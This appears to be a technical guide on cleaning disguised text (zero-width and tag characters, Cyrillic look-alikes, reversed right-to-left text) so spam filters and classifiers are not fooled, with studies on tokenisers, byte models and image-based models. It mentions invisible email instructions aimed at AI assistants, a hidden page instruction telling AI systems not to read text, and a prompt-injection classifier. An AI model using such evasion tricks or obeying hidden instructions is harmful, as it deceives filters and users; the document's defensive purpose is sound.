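NFKC never changes text made up only of ASCII characters (the 128 basic letters, digits, punctuation marks and controls), so it leaves "refnud" as it is.

The last two rows show errors introduced by NFKC. The raised 2 was a footnote mark, and NFKC turned it into an ordinary digit, which makes the refund look ten times as large. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". It compares NFKC to changing between capitals and lowercase, which helps software find the core meaning of a text but isn't always appropriate. A rule that puts a space before fractions and marks raised digits would prevent both errors if it runs before NFKC.

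### Deleting invisible characters

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, used nine detectors of machine-written text to measure how well simple cleaning reversed several kinds of alteration. Cleaning exactly restored 97% of the texts that were full of zero-width characters. The other 3% differed only because NFKC, a form of Unicode normalization, had changed characters that were already in the originals. After cleaning, all nine detectors performed as they did on unaltered text.

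Cleaning also protected human writers from being wrongly flagged. At a threshold that flagged about 1% of unaltered human texts, one detector flagged 98.5% of human texts containing zero-width characters, but only 1.0% after cleaning. These characters can get into a text by accident. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes a pipeline for cleaning scanned books, notes that OCR software sometimes adds zero-width spaces. A spam filter that reacted to these characters as the detector did could block honest senders.

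The rule should delete each invisible character rather than replace it with a space, since a space inside "refund" would turn it into "re fund". A rule that lists only zero-width spaces will miss soft hyphens, joiners, variation selectors and tag characters. Unicode gives all of these the property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, which software can use to find them. The deletion should come before NFKC because an invisible character between a letter and a combining accent stops NFKC from merging the two.

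### Choosing a table of look-alikes

Unicode's list of look-alike characters, usually called the confusables data, seems the obvious choice for the fourth step. Shill and Nandi compared its 1,861 entries that map to ASCII characters with their own table of 47 pairs.

| Measure | 47-pair table | Unicode's list |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted characters removed | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Catch rate after cleaning, as a share of the rate on unaltered text | 86% to 104% | 80% to 105% |
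| Unaltered texts changed | 3% | 15% |
| Detectors that wrongly flagged more unaltered human texts | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The longer list removed far more look-alikes but did not clearly improve detection. It also damaged ordinary text more, partly because it maps a capital "I" to a lowercase "l", which turns "CLAIM" into "CLAlM".

The short table included the Greek letter that looks like "I" but not the Cyrillic one, so only 31% of the texts with look-alikes were restored exactly. The few look-alikes that remained made little difference to the detectors.

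Running NFKC first makes Unicode's list of confusable characters safer to use. If a mathematical bold 1 appears in "account10", the list alone gives "accountlo", while NFKC gives the correct digit. paultendo removed every entry that NFKC already handles, which left about 613 of roughly 6,565. paultendo's *confusable detection without nfkc* describes a Python library that looks up every character without normalising it first.

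The developer recommends using the list to detect and reject suspicious names, and never to rewrite them. That suits a website where people choose usernames. But a spam filter can't reject every email that contains a Cyrillic letter, so it has to convert the letters. It needs the converted text only for scoring.

No list of lookalike characters is complete. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo compared 23,317 code points across 230 fonts. Nearly half of the 793 characters are plain vertical strokes from obscure scripts. Unicode's list also changes between versions, whereas the NFKC result for an existing character does not. A tester should record which version the pipeline used.

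### Capitals, spacing and spelling

Look-alike mapping has to come before lowercasing. The Cyrillic "Т" in "ТODAY" looks exactly like a Latin "T", but its lowercase form, "т", doesn't look like a "t", so a table of look-alikes may no longer convert it. Some models, including the version of BERT described earlier, lowercase the text themselves, so the mapping must happen before the text reaches the model's normaliser.

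The order also matters within the spacing step. Suppose a sender puts one space between the letters of "your refund" and three between the words. Software that joins runs of single letters before reducing every gap to one space gets "your refund". Software that reduces the gaps first loses the word boundary and gets "yourrefund".

Reducing each gap between words to a single space still works well against extra spaces. In Shill and Nandi's test, it brought all nine detectors back to between 90% and 100% of their usual catch rate. Without it, at least one detector caught nothing. Reducing the gaps also made one detector wrongly flag more unaltered human texts. It doesn't fix "re fund", where the single space is in the wrong place.

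Spelling correction is the riskiest step because it can add false evidence. A checker might change the surname "Fundin" to "funding" and make an ordinary letter look more like an offer of credit. How much correction helps depends on the classifier. Misspellings lowered the catch rate of Shill and Nandi's best detector only from 74% to 72%, so correcting them could have helped little. Correction could help more with a filter for four-word messages, where one misspelled word may be most of the evidence.

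### Why display order comes first

Sans AI, a browser extension from RMIT University in Melbourne, shows what happens when software skips the first step. It is advertised as making text readable for people but not for the programs that collect text for AI. MacWright examined its output on 4 December (*Sans AI*, 2026).

The tool's "Social" setting produces text for pasting into a post. A reader sees "Okay, so how does this thing work? Let's find out." Without its invisible characters, the stored text is:

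,уаkО оѕ wоh ѕеоd ѕіht htgnі ?krоw tеLѕ' dnіf .tuо

The tool stores the letters backwards and surrounds them with right-to-left controls, which make them display in the correct order. It also replaces many of the letters with Cyrillic look-alikes and inserts joiners and other invisible characters among them.

| Steps | Result for the first word |
|---|---|
| Work out display order, delete invisible characters, map look-alikes | Okay, |
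| Delete invisible characters, map look-alikes | ,yakO |

A rule that deletes all invisible characters also deletes the right-to-left controls, and then nothing in the text shows which letters were in reverse. Reversing every word doesn't restore the text. For example, the tool stores "thing" as two groups, "ht" and "gni", each with its own controls. Deleting the controls leaves "htgni", and reversing that gives "ingth".

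The Unicode Consortium's method for comparing look-alike strings first works out display order and swaps brackets that face the other way in right-to-left text. However, the standard lets software skip the rearrangement if the text has no letters from right-to-left scripts such as Hebrew or Arabic. As worded, this shortcut would apply to this text, whose letters are all Latin or Cyrillic, so software that uses the shortcut should also check for right-to-left controls.

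*DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that deletes the control characters but does not reorder the letters, so text from Sans AI would reach the detector backwards.

A rule that converts Cyrillic letters only inside otherwise Latin words would leave the word "so" unchanged, because both of its letters are Cyrillic. Software would have to look at the neighbouring words to tell that the sentence is in English.

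The "Web" setting defeats this kind of cleaning completely. It replaces the letters with private-use code points, which have no characters assigned to them in Unicode, and supplies a font that draws them as letters. MacWright saw no connection at first glance between the code points and the letters. Software would have to read the font or work from an image of the page to recover the message. The page also contains a hidden instruction, in plain English, for AI systems not to read the text. A program that extracts all the page's text could therefore give a classifier this instruction but none of the message in readable form.

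MacWright concludes that the "Social" tricks are well known and probably only mildly confusing to text-collecting programs. The harm to people who use screen readers is more certain.

### An invisible character inside "funding"

In early 2026, Microsoft was searching email for instructions that people couldn't see but AI assistants might follow. Its search rule matched every message that contained an invisible tag character. The first version raised false alarms over the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain these characters. The Welsh flag, for example, consists of a black flag, the invisible letters "gbwls" and an invisible end marker. After Microsoft excluded the three flags, most of the remaining matches came from email security services, mailbox providers and researchers who were forwarding or testing tag characters.

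On 8 February, the rule matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, and matches peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. The new messages offered business loans and lines of credit, and the ones Microsoft examined contained no hidden instructions. The senders had put an invisible tag space (U+E0020) inside words such as "funding", so that a filter received "fun", the tag character and "ding".

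The messages came almost entirely on weekdays, from about 150 finance-themed domains. The names of the 20 busiest domains were all built from the same 28 words, including "capital", "boost" and "funding". Most of the mail went out through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email marketing company, which helped it look like ordinary advertising. By late March, the weekday volume had fallen by roughly 80%, and it dropped sharply again after 15 May. The wider campaign started before the senders adopted tag characters and continued after they stopped using them.

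Deleting the tag character restores "funding", but converting it to its visible counterpart would produce "fun ding" and leave the word split.

According to Microsoft, layers of its filter that didn't depend on the tag character flagged over 99% of the messages. These layers check, among other things, the reputation of the sender and the links, signs of brand impersonation, and text extracted from an image of the message. The figure covers all these layers together, so it doesn't show how well a text classifier would have done alone. A small company's filter may have little besides a text classifier.

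ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its own moderation system gives messages the same verdict with or without invisible characters. That suggests the system cleans the text properly, but its verdicts may still be wrong, since most of the campaign had passed through ActiveCampaign's platform.

A rare character is a warning sign. Ordinary email almost never contains tag characters outside the three flags, so one in the middle of an English word is strong evidence that somebody has tampered with the text. Deleting the character destroys that evidence, so the pipeline should count unusual characters and record their positions before removing them.

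The count should raise a message's spam score but should not alone determine whether the message is classified as spam. The finance-themed domains accounted for about 96% of the messages the rule flagged, but before 9 February most of its matches were harmless. A filter that blocked every match would have gone from usually wrong to usually right between one week and the next. Joiners are much weaker evidence than tag characters because many emoji and several languages need them.

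### Alterations that the rules did not foresee

Cleaning rules often work well against the alterations their authors anticipated. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, tested rules that replace look-alike characters with standard ones, join spaced-out letters, shorten repeated letters and restore letters that were replaced by digits, while leaving links, email addresses and numbers unchanged. On 520 test messages, six kinds of alteration changed an average of 8.7% of the classifier's predictions without cleaning and 3.0% with it. The paper calls this test "a partly closed loop" because it covers only alterations that its authors could generate themselves.

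*Antares-Smaug* tested cleaning rules outside that loop. Khan and P wrote one set for Laya, their decision model, using only some of their alterations as a guide. These rules deleted zero-width spaces and converted Cyrillic letters inside Latin words. Khan and P finalized them before seeing any results for the remaining alterations, which included 12 Unicode changes. They also wrote a broader set with the full list of alterations in mind. It applied NFKC, deleted all format characters, control characters and variation selectors, removed accents from Latin letters, and mapped Greek and Cyrillic look-alikes.

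| Cleaning | Right answers lost, average of 12 Unicode changes |
|---|---|
| None | 34.9% |
| Narrow rules, fixed in advance | 23.7% |
| Broad rules, written with the list in mind | 1.5% |

Even the narrow rules' modest gain probably came from changes they were designed for. The 12 changes appear to include weaker and stronger versions of those changes: Cyrillic look-alikes for 10% of letters, Cyrillic look-alikes wherever possible, and a zero-width space after every character. Laya lost 5.7%, 57% and 72% of its right answers under these three changes, respectively. Repairing all three completely would lower the average loss by (5.7 + 57 + 72) ÷ 12, or 11.2 points, which matches the drop from 34.9% to 23.7%. If the narrow rules did repair all three, they did almost nothing against the other nine.

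The broad rules show how much cleaning can achieve when the people who write the rules know which changes to expect. The rules probably wouldn't work as well on text from Sans AI, because they delete direction controls without rearranging the letters. One of the 12 changes did use a right-to-left override, but Laya lost only 2.6% of its right answers to it, even without cleaning. That suggests the letters were stored in their normal order. If so, a reader would have seen them backwards, while the model received them in the correct order.

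Neither set of rules changed the fine-tuned model's overall accuracy on unaltered text. However, the artificial test items probably contain fewer footnote marks, unusual names and stray symbols than real email.

An average over fixed alterations can also overstate how well cleaning protects against someone who keeps trying. Khan and P simulated repeated attempts by adding misleading sentences to the text. With the narrow rules in place, an average sentence made Laya choose the sender's preferred answer 18% of the time, but the best of 34 sentences for each item succeeded 84% of the time. They didn't run the same simulation with character changes. A tester can at least avoid the closed loop by having one person write the cleaning rules and another choose the alterations.

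### Costs for other languages, emoji and code

**Joiners.** Some languages need the invisible characters that a pipeline deletes. Besides the Persian word above, the Unicode Consortium cites the Malayalam word for "eyewitness", which is incorrect without its non-joiner. Deleting the space from the Sinhala name for Sri Lanka leaves the name legible, but deleting the joiner changes the shape of "Sri" unacceptably. The Consortium defines the contexts in which joiners can affect how letters connect, so software can use those definitions to keep joiners in Persian or Sinhala and delete them from "refund".

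Deleting zero-width spaces discards information about where words end in languages such as Thai. The *Institutional Books* pipeline removes them anyway because OCR software adds them inconsistently.

Mady and colleagues' pipeline strips combining marks, such as accents. This does limited harm in English, the language they tested, but in Russian it turns "мой", the masculine singular form of "my", into "мои", the plural. In Hindi, deleting every combining mark would delete vowels.

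**Mixed scripts.** Converting every Cyrillic look-alike to Latin letters would turn the Russian word "сор" ("litter") into "cop". The Unicode Consortium warns that a search for words with look-alikes in another alphabet will flag many legitimate words, and it suggests using context to judge them. The Cyrillic "сігсӀе", which looks like "circle", is reasonable in a web address with a Cyrillic ending but suspicious in front of ".com". A pipeline can likewise check which alphabet the surrounding words in a message use. A person may still need to review a bilingual message.

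Many emoji consist of several simpler ones held together by zero-width joiners. Deleting the joiner from the emoji of a woman at a computer leaves a woman and a separate laptop. This probably has little effect on a spam score, but the text no longer matches what the sender wrote.

**Code.** In Python, the spaces at the start of a line are part of the program's structure, so reducing them can break the program. Lowercasing can make two different variable names identical, and a spelling checker may wrongly change both. The pipeline should leave code unchanged, as the *Baszta* rules do with links and email addresses.

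### Cleaning the training data

A developer can clean the examples a classifier learns from, the messages it later scores, or both. Mady and colleagues tested all four combinations, including no cleaning, on their detector of machine-written text. The table shows the share of machine-written texts the detector caught at a threshold that flagged 1% of human texts.

| Training examples | Scoring the text as it arrived | Scoring cleaned text |
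|---|---|---|
| Not cleaned | 93.78% | 96.57% |
| Cleaned | 79.48% | 94.52% |

The best result came from training on uncleaned text and cleaning only the text the detector scored. Cleaning the training text as well turned many altered examples into exact copies of their originals, and deduplication then removed them. In a sample of 1,892 texts from one source, only 1,223 distinct texts remained. A detector trained on the cleaned text therefore learned nothing from look-alike or invisible characters, and it had trouble when they appeared in uncleaned text.

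Cleaning text before scoring it helped with only two of the twelve kinds of text in the test. The catch rate rose from 11.05% to 96.98% for texts with look-alike characters, and from 1.12% to 96.98% for texts with zero-width spaces. The low figures probably belong to the detector trained on cleaned text, since two failures that large would lower an average over twelve kinds by about 15 points, which matches the gap in the table's bottom row. A company could cause the same failures by cleaning its training text but forgetting to add the cleaning step to its live filter.

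### Keeping the original beside the cleaned copy

Software should never overwrite a message with its cleaned version. The *Institutional Books* pipeline cleans the text it stores only lightly. It applies NFKC and other harsh steps to a temporary copy, which it uses for tasks such as finding duplicate pages. *Data interference* (2025), a study of emoji and look-alikes in text collections, also uses NFKC but notes that this can be "destructive", so it records the original characters alongside the normalised ones.

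A spam filter can also score both copies. The scores in this table are invented, except those for "V1agra", which are the word probabilities from Paul Graham's filter.

| Text | Original score | Cleaned score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Claim your rеfund today", with a Cyrillic "е" | 0.35 | 0.96 | The look-alike hid a word that matters |
| "V1agra" | 0.9998 | 0.9848 | The disguise was stronger evidence than the word |
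| A Persian message with non-joiners | 0.04 | 0.40 | Cleaning damaged the text |
| An ordinary refund notice | 0.10 | 0.10 | Cleaning changed nothing important |

The simplest way to combine the two scores is to use the higher one. That catches both the disguised "refund" and "V1agra", but it also increases false positives. If the filter would flag 2% of legitimate messages using either copy alone, it will flag between 2% and 4% using the higher score, depending on how many messages are flagged in both copies. The tester therefore has to set the threshold again using legitimate mail.

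The difference between the scores is useful too. Shill and Nandi mention a 2025 detector by Sai Teja and colleagues that passes the discrepancy between the raw and cleaned text to a classifier as extra evidence. A simpler filter could send messages with a large difference to a person for review. A large difference shouldn't count as proof of spam, as the Persian message shows.

To find out what caused a difference, the tester can run the pipeline one step at a time and score the text after each step. If the score of the Persian message jumps when the software deletes the non-joiners, the tester knows which rule to narrow. Equal scores are less informative because they may mean either that the message is ordinary or that neither copy contains anything the classifier can use, as with the private-use characters from Sans AI.

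## Choosing a model that tolerates altered text

Some alterations, such as "Refnud", "re fund" or a word drawn from hash signs, can pass through cleaning and reach the classifier unchanged because no fixed rule restores them. A developer can prepare the classifier for such text by changing its training or its tokeniser, or can replace it with a model that reads bytes or images. Most of the evidence on these options comes from question-answering tests, so the gains for a spam filter may be larger or smaller than those reported.

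### Training on altered text

The simplest method is to make altered copies of the training messages and give each copy the same label as its original. With enough examples, the classifier can learn to associate "r3fund" with the same label as "refund". This takes extra training time but doesn't slow the finished filter.

The developer should alter legitimate messages as well as spam. If only the spam contains digits in place of letters, the classifier may learn to treat such digits as a sign of spam and flag legitimate messages from customers who write that way. The developer should also leave some messages of both kinds unaltered so that the classifier remains accurate on ordinary mail.

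Training can't help with information that the model never receives. Retraining barely helped the word-based hate speech classifiers of 2018 handle missing spaces, because removing the spaces turned every message into the same "unknown" marker.

A model's tolerance for some alterations also doesn't reliably carry over to new kinds. The detector that Mady and colleagues trained on cleaned text had trouble with look-alike letters and zero-width spaces, even though its training text probably still included other alterations, such as misspellings.

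A developer can check whether training on some kinds of alteration helps with others by leaving one kind out. For example, the developer could train the filter on digits, swapped letters and extra spaces, then test it on messages with missing spaces. If it does no better on those than a filter trained only on clean text, it has learned to handle particular alterations rather than altered text in general. Alterations from reported spam are worth including because senders tend to reuse the same few.

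### Training on varied tokenisations

A developer can also train a model on unfamiliar splits of a word without changing any letters. BPE-dropout, which Provilkov and colleagues introduced in 2020, skips some merges at random during training. If the tokeniser in the five-merge example skips the last merge, the model receives re + fund, and if it skips the fourth, the model receives re + fu + nd. After training, the tokeniser applies every merge, so the filter runs at its normal speed.

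The amount of splitting is hard to control. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, applied BPE-dropout to one sentence 50,000 times. It added an average of 0.75 splits when each merge had a 10% chance of being skipped, and 22 when the chance was 50%. At 50%, individual runs added anywhere from 6 to 44 splits.

A newer method, StochasTok, starts with the normal tokens, picks one at random and replaces it with two smaller tokens from the vocabulary. It repeats this until it has made the chosen number of splits. This process can't produce some splits. For example, it can't split "revolution" into re + vol + ution unless the vocabulary contains "revol" or "volution", because the first split has to produce one of them.

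In their April 2026 study, Steger and colleagues wrote two versions without this gap. StochasTok-Uni sets the number of pieces for each token, then samples with equal probability from all the ways to make that many. Uniform-K samples from all the ways to add a given number of splits to the whole text, so its pieces can also cross the usual token boundaries.

The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to answer questions about the letters in words, such as which of four words ends in "o". They then gave it questions tokenized normally and questions split into tokens at random.

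| Splits added during training | Accuracy with normal tokens | Accuracy with random splits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 64.2% |
| StochasTok, one per ten tokens | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Uniform-K, one per ten tokens | 93.8% | 89.0% |
| StochasTok, one per two tokens | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Uniform-K, one per two tokens | 96.2% | 95.6% |

With enough splits in training, the loss almost disappeared and the choice of method hardly mattered. The choice mattered more when a program searched for the splits most likely to cause a mistake. The normally trained model then got 6.1% right, while one trained with Uniform-K got 69.6%. This worst case matters mainly for systems that, unlike an email filter, accept tokens directly.

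Steger and colleagues also derived a limit on how far the output of a simplified, one-layer model can move when at most k tokens change:

γ = √2 × ‖W‖ × (d ÷ (d − 1))² × C₁ × C₂ × √k

W is the table of token vectors, d is the length of each vector, and ‖W‖ is the most that the table can stretch a difference between two inputs. C₁ and C₂ limit the stretching in the rest of the model. The proof represents each token as a list of 0s with a single 1 marking its place in the vocabulary. Swapping one token for another removes one 1 and adds another, which is a distance of √2, and k swaps produce a distance of √(2k). Multiplying this distance by the maximum stretch of each later step gives the limit. Changing four times as many tokens therefore doubles the limit.

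The formula gives only weak support for the training method. Varied splits would lower the limit only if they made ‖W‖, C₁ or C₂ smaller, which the study doesn't prove. The proof also assumes that each change replaces one token with another in the same position, whereas splitting a token shifts every later token by one position. The experiments are better evidence, because after training on varied splits, the model's internal representations of differently split versions of a word were closer together.

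These results don't show that the training helps with altered letters, so Steger and colleagues tested it on a benchmark from *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), which contains simple questions rewritten with typing errors, unusual characters and other changes. They trained two versions of a very small model (50 million parameters) from scratch, one with varied splits and one without. With ordinary tokenisation, training with varied splits lowered overall accuracy from 37.5% to 36.2%.

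Among the individual changes, accuracy rose from 29.3% to 41.5% on questions with keyboard slips but fell from 58.5% to 41.5% on questions with contractions. The rise matches going from 12 to 17 correct answers out of 41, a gain of five questions. A developer should treat varied tokenisation as protection against unusual token splits, and test separately whether it helps with typos such as "refubd".

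### Changing the tokeniser

Meta tried to fix the tokeniser itself in Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier for detecting text meant to override an AI system's instructions. The company announced it in April 2025 as part of a set of security tools (The Hacker News, *Meta Launches LlamaFirewall Framework*, 2025). Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, states that the modified tokeniser resists inserted whitespace and fragmented tokens, but doesn't explain the modification.

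The new classifier is much better than the old one, but the card doesn't show how much the tokeniser contributed. With each set to flag 1% of harmless English texts, the new classifier caught 97.5% of attacks and the old one caught 21.2%. Meta credits a new loss function, the formula that measures a model's errors during training. Meta also expanded the training data. The card reports no test on text with extra spaces and no comparison of the two tokenisers in otherwise identical models.

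Altıntaş and colleagues made that kind of comparison for 14 existing tokenisers. They trained a model of about 1 billion parameters with each one, using the same design, starting values and mixture of training data and changing only the tokeniser. They then measured how much of its accuracy on unaltered questions each model lost when the questions were altered. The rows are named after the models that the tokenisers come from, so the "GPT-4o" row describes a small model with GPT-4o's tokeniser, not GPT-4o itself.

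| Tokeniser | English spelling and grammar errors | English noise, such as typos and look-alikes | Unicode styling, such as enclosed letters | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 8% | 10% | 51% | 17% |
| XGLM | 10% | 12% | 11% | 22% |
| ByT5 | 4% | 14% | 53% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 16% | 55% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 | 11% | 15% | 59% | 26% |

XGLM loses little performance on text with Unicode styling because its tokeniser applies NFKC normalisation before splitting it. A developer can get the same protection for any model by applying NFKC to the input first.

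TokenMonster had the lowest average loss of accuracy, with a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens, all learned from English. It looks ahead before choosing where to split the text and limits the number of ways the same word can be tokenised. For example, it treats "hello" the same at the start of a text as after a space, where many tokenisers use two different tokens. However, its model was less accurate on unaltered questions, so a smaller percentage loss doesn't necessarily mean more right answers.

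Choosing a larger model with the same tokeniser helped little. Models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost an average of 26%, 26% and 22% of their accuracy when the text was altered. The larger models were more accurate on ordinary text, but they lost about the same share of that accuracy for alterations other than typing errors and similar noise.

Replacing a tokeniser usually means retraining the model, because the model learned its token vectors for a particular vocabulary. For an existing spam filter, it is easier to first try cleaning the incoming text and adding altered copies of messages to the training data.

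### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model has no learned vocabulary to disrupt. ByT5, Google's best-known early model of this kind, needs 259 tokens, one for each of the 256 possible bytes plus three special markers. This table gives each altered word's edit distance from "refund", first in tokens from the five-merge example and then in bytes.

| Altered word | Token edits | Byte edits |
|---|---|---|
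| Refund, with a capital | 3 | 1 |
| reffund | 3 | 1 |
| r3fund | 3 | 1 |
| refnud | 5 | 2 |
| rеfund, with a Cyrillic "е" | 4 | 2 |
| refund, with a zero-width space inside | 5 | 3 |
| 𝐫𝐞𝐟𝐮𝐧𝐝, in mathematical bold | 24 | 24 |

With byte input, a small change to the letters is a small change to the input, but a look-alike letter still has different bytes. The Latin "e" is the byte 65 in hexadecimal and the Cyrillic "е" is the pair D0 B5, so a model can't tell from the bytes alone that they look the same. If the Cyrillic letter replaces the "e" in "refund", the model can use the five intact letters or learn the substitution from examples. In the mathematical bold version, no letters are intact, because each one takes four bytes and none of those bytes occur in the plain word. This is consistent with ByT5's 53% loss on Unicode styling, which is about as bad as the losses with subword tokenisers.

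Models that read bytes instead of tokens need more computation because their inputs are longer. "Claim your refund today" is 23 bytes but might be only four tokens. To reduce the computation, newer models group the bytes before the largest part of the network processes them. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) uses a small model to estimate how hard each byte is to predict, and starts a new group where prediction becomes difficult. Its groups average about 4.5 bytes. H-Net, from *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns where to put the boundaries as part of its training.

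Both studies used HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most natural of four endings to a passage, so guessing would score 25%. Each compared its byte model with a token-based model that used similar compute. The models had 8 billion parameters in the first study and about 1.3 billion in the second.

| Change to the text | Tokens (8B) | Byte Latent Transformer (8B) | Tokens (1.3B) | H-Net (1.3B) |
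|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 80.6% | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| Spaced-out capitals | 45.6% | 57.9% | 31.6% | 31.1% |
| 10% of characters deleted | 53.8% | 58.2% | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| Random capitals | 55.3% | 65.7% | 28.0% | 44.1% |
| Some characters repeated | 57.0% | 66.6% | 28.5% | 33.0% |
| All capitals | 72.9% | 77.3% | 43.0% | 61.7% |

The byte models did better in nearly every row, and H-Net's advantage was largest for changes in case. H-Net was trained only on clean text, so it hadn't learned these alterations from examples. It had no advantage on spaced-out capitals, where both small models scored close to chance.

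More training data can offset the disadvantage of reading text as tokens. Llama 3.1, a token-based model trained on 16 times as much text as the Byte Latent Transformer, matched its average of 64.3% across the five alterations and scored higher on spaced-out capitals, 61.3% to 57.9%. Someone choosing between finished models should therefore compare their results rather than assume that the byte model will do better.

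Robustness scores can also make a weak model look better than it is. H-Net's study tested a simpler byte model that didn't group its input. On altered text, it averaged 30.7%, almost the same as a token-based model's 30.9%, but its robustness score was 36.9, against 20.2 for the token-based model. The score matches the share of above-chance accuracy that remains after the text is altered, and the byte model had much less accuracy to lose, averaging only 40.5% on clean text against the token-based model's 54.5%.

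Later work mostly points the same way:

- In *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025), a token-based model lost three times as much accuracy on text in all capitals as a model that builds words from bytes.
- *H-Net++* (2025) tested Persian text with corrupted non-joiners. Its byte model stayed above 50% accuracy with 40% corruption, while token-based models failed badly beyond 20%.
- *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) converted existing models to byte input, which avoids training from scratch. An early stage of one converted Llama model beat the original on several kinds of noise.
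- *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) found byte models ahead of a token-based Llama 3.2 on the same five alterations of HellaSwag. Even so, its standard H-Net averaged only 30.5%.
- In November 2026, *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) reported an average of 29.00% on clean and altered text, against 27.73% for a token-based model.

The last two results are only a few points above guessing, so they are weak evidence about a filter that has to be right most of the time. The five alterations in these HellaSwag tests also don't include look-alike letters or invisible characters. A byte-level filter still needs its input cleaned of those. It also needs training examples in every language it will handle, even though it can represent text in all of them.

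### Models that read images of text

A model that works from an image receives what the reader sees. If a font draws Cyrillic "е" and Latin "e" identically, "rеfund" and "refund" produce the same pixels, so the substitution can't mislead the model. A zero-width space is normally invisible in the image too. Only a model that works from images receives position, colour and highlighting directly. A text or byte model may receive the web code for a yellow background, but it has to work out how that code would look on a screen.

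PIXEL, a research model from 2022, learned language by filling in hidden patches in images of text. More recent work starts with models that can already interpret pictures. Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe SeeTok in *See the Text*. SeeTok draws text as an image, divides the image into small squares and turns every four squares into one unit of input. They adapted Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, by training it on about 658,000 instructions drawn as images.

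SeeTok needed less than a quarter as many input units as the text version. On one set of questions, it processed the input and wrote 64 tokens in 3.34 seconds, compared with 5.02 seconds for the text version. Its average score across five tests was about the same (37.8, compared with 37.3 for the text version), but on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 52.5%, compared with 61.9%.

Xing and colleagues then altered the MMLU questions with shuffled letters, typing errors, accented look-alike letters and changed words. SeeTok lost less accuracy than the text version at every strength of alteration. But it started 9.4 points behind, so it would have to lose 9.4 points less to match the text version's accuracy. SeeTok had also received extra training that the text version apparently hadn't, so image input may not explain the whole difference.

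They also compared the models' representations of original and altered sentences, where 1 means most similar. For a sentence beginning "Teh mornnig sun fltierd trough the teers", the similarity to the original was 0.90 with images and 0.53 with text. But the image version also gave a similarity of 0.86 between a sentence about sipping coffee and a garbled version ending in "the rich people warmth and". High similarity can therefore mean that a model has missed a change in meaning, and a spam filter has to notice when "refund" becomes "defund".

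Nor does image input do much for scrambled words. Asked to unscramble 3,200 of them, SeeTok managed 12.5% and the text version 10.9%.

SeeTok's language results are more encouraging. In eight languages with little training data, including Georgian and Kyrgyz, it used 0.48 units per word, compared with 3.88 for the usual tokeniser. Its translations into English also scored higher, at 58.1 compared with 54.8 for a text version trained on the same examples.

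SeeTok as tested would lose a message's layout, because it draws plain text in its own font on one long strip. To use layout and highlighting, a filter has to take a screenshot of the message as the recipient's program displays it. The screenshot adds time, and the filter's designers have to choose a screen width and a way to handle very long messages.

Another option is to run OCR on the screenshot and pass the extracted text to an ordinary classifier, as Microsoft does in one layer of its email filter. OCR can turn look-alikes back into the expected letters and ignore invisible characters. But its output is plain text, so any highlighting is lost again, and the classifier receives any mistakes the OCR program makes.

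### When the image itself is altered

Image input has its own weaknesses. *AIRRI*, the October 2026 study that turns teachers' reading material into images, tried to exploit them by adding 3 pixels between letters and 15 between words, giving each letter a random opacity, and laying faint diagonal stripes over the page. Three OCR programs then transcribed nine assignments.

| OCR program | Character errors, clean | Character errors, altered | Word errors, clean | Word errors, altered |
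|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR | 6.9% | 55.9% | 24.9% | 96.7% |
| Tesseract | 2.3% | 100% | 10.7% | 100% |
| GOT-OCR2 | 30.7% | 48.1% | 63.3% | 61.9% |

On a second set of texts, the character error rate of GOT-OCR2, the newest design of the three, rose from 0.8% to 90.4%, while Tesseract's reached only 38.8%. Because the rankings differ so much between the two sets, one test is not enough to show that either program is a safe choice.

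The stripes probably did most of the damage. When the researchers tested some of the changes separately at several strengths, stripes added an average of 35.9 percentage points to the character error rate. Varying the opacity added 6.3, and scattering spots over the image added 4.0. They reported no separate figure for spacing, so the study can't show whether wider gaps alone would hinder OCR.

There is much less evidence on whether people can read the altered text. The researchers interviewed four experts in typography, design and cognitive psychology but didn't ask people to type what they read. All four experts found a version with vertical stripes readable and one with diagonal stripes unreadable. The full design used stripes at 25 degrees, so the high error rates come from a design that people may also be unable to read. The experts accepted letters with 50% variation in opacity, but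 the full design used 60%.

*AIRRI* shows that OCR can fail completely on an altered image, but it doesn't show that spacing and opacity can stop machines from reading text that people can still read. A filter that relies on screenshots therefore needs its own tests with patterned backgrounds, faint letters and unusual spacing, as well as a rule for what to do when OCR returns nothing.

### A large general model as a second reader

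Even badly damaged text can be useful to a strong language model. In July 2026, the *AIRRI* researchers gave the OCR output to ChatGPT and asked it to complete the assignments. Its answers earned 14 of 18 points with EasyOCR's text, in which nearly every word counted as wrong, 17 with the clean images, and none with Tesseract's text. The test was small, with one attempt at each of nine assignments. The results also don't show that ChatGPT recovered every word, because a few surviving words may be enough to reveal an essay topic.

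A large model is too slow and expensive to check all of a company's email, but it can check the messages that a small filter flags as suspicious. Suppose the filter takes 20 milliseconds per message and sends 2% of messages to a large model that takes 2 seconds. The average time per message rises to 60 milliseconds (20 + 0.02 × 2,000), although each flagged message takes just over two seconds.

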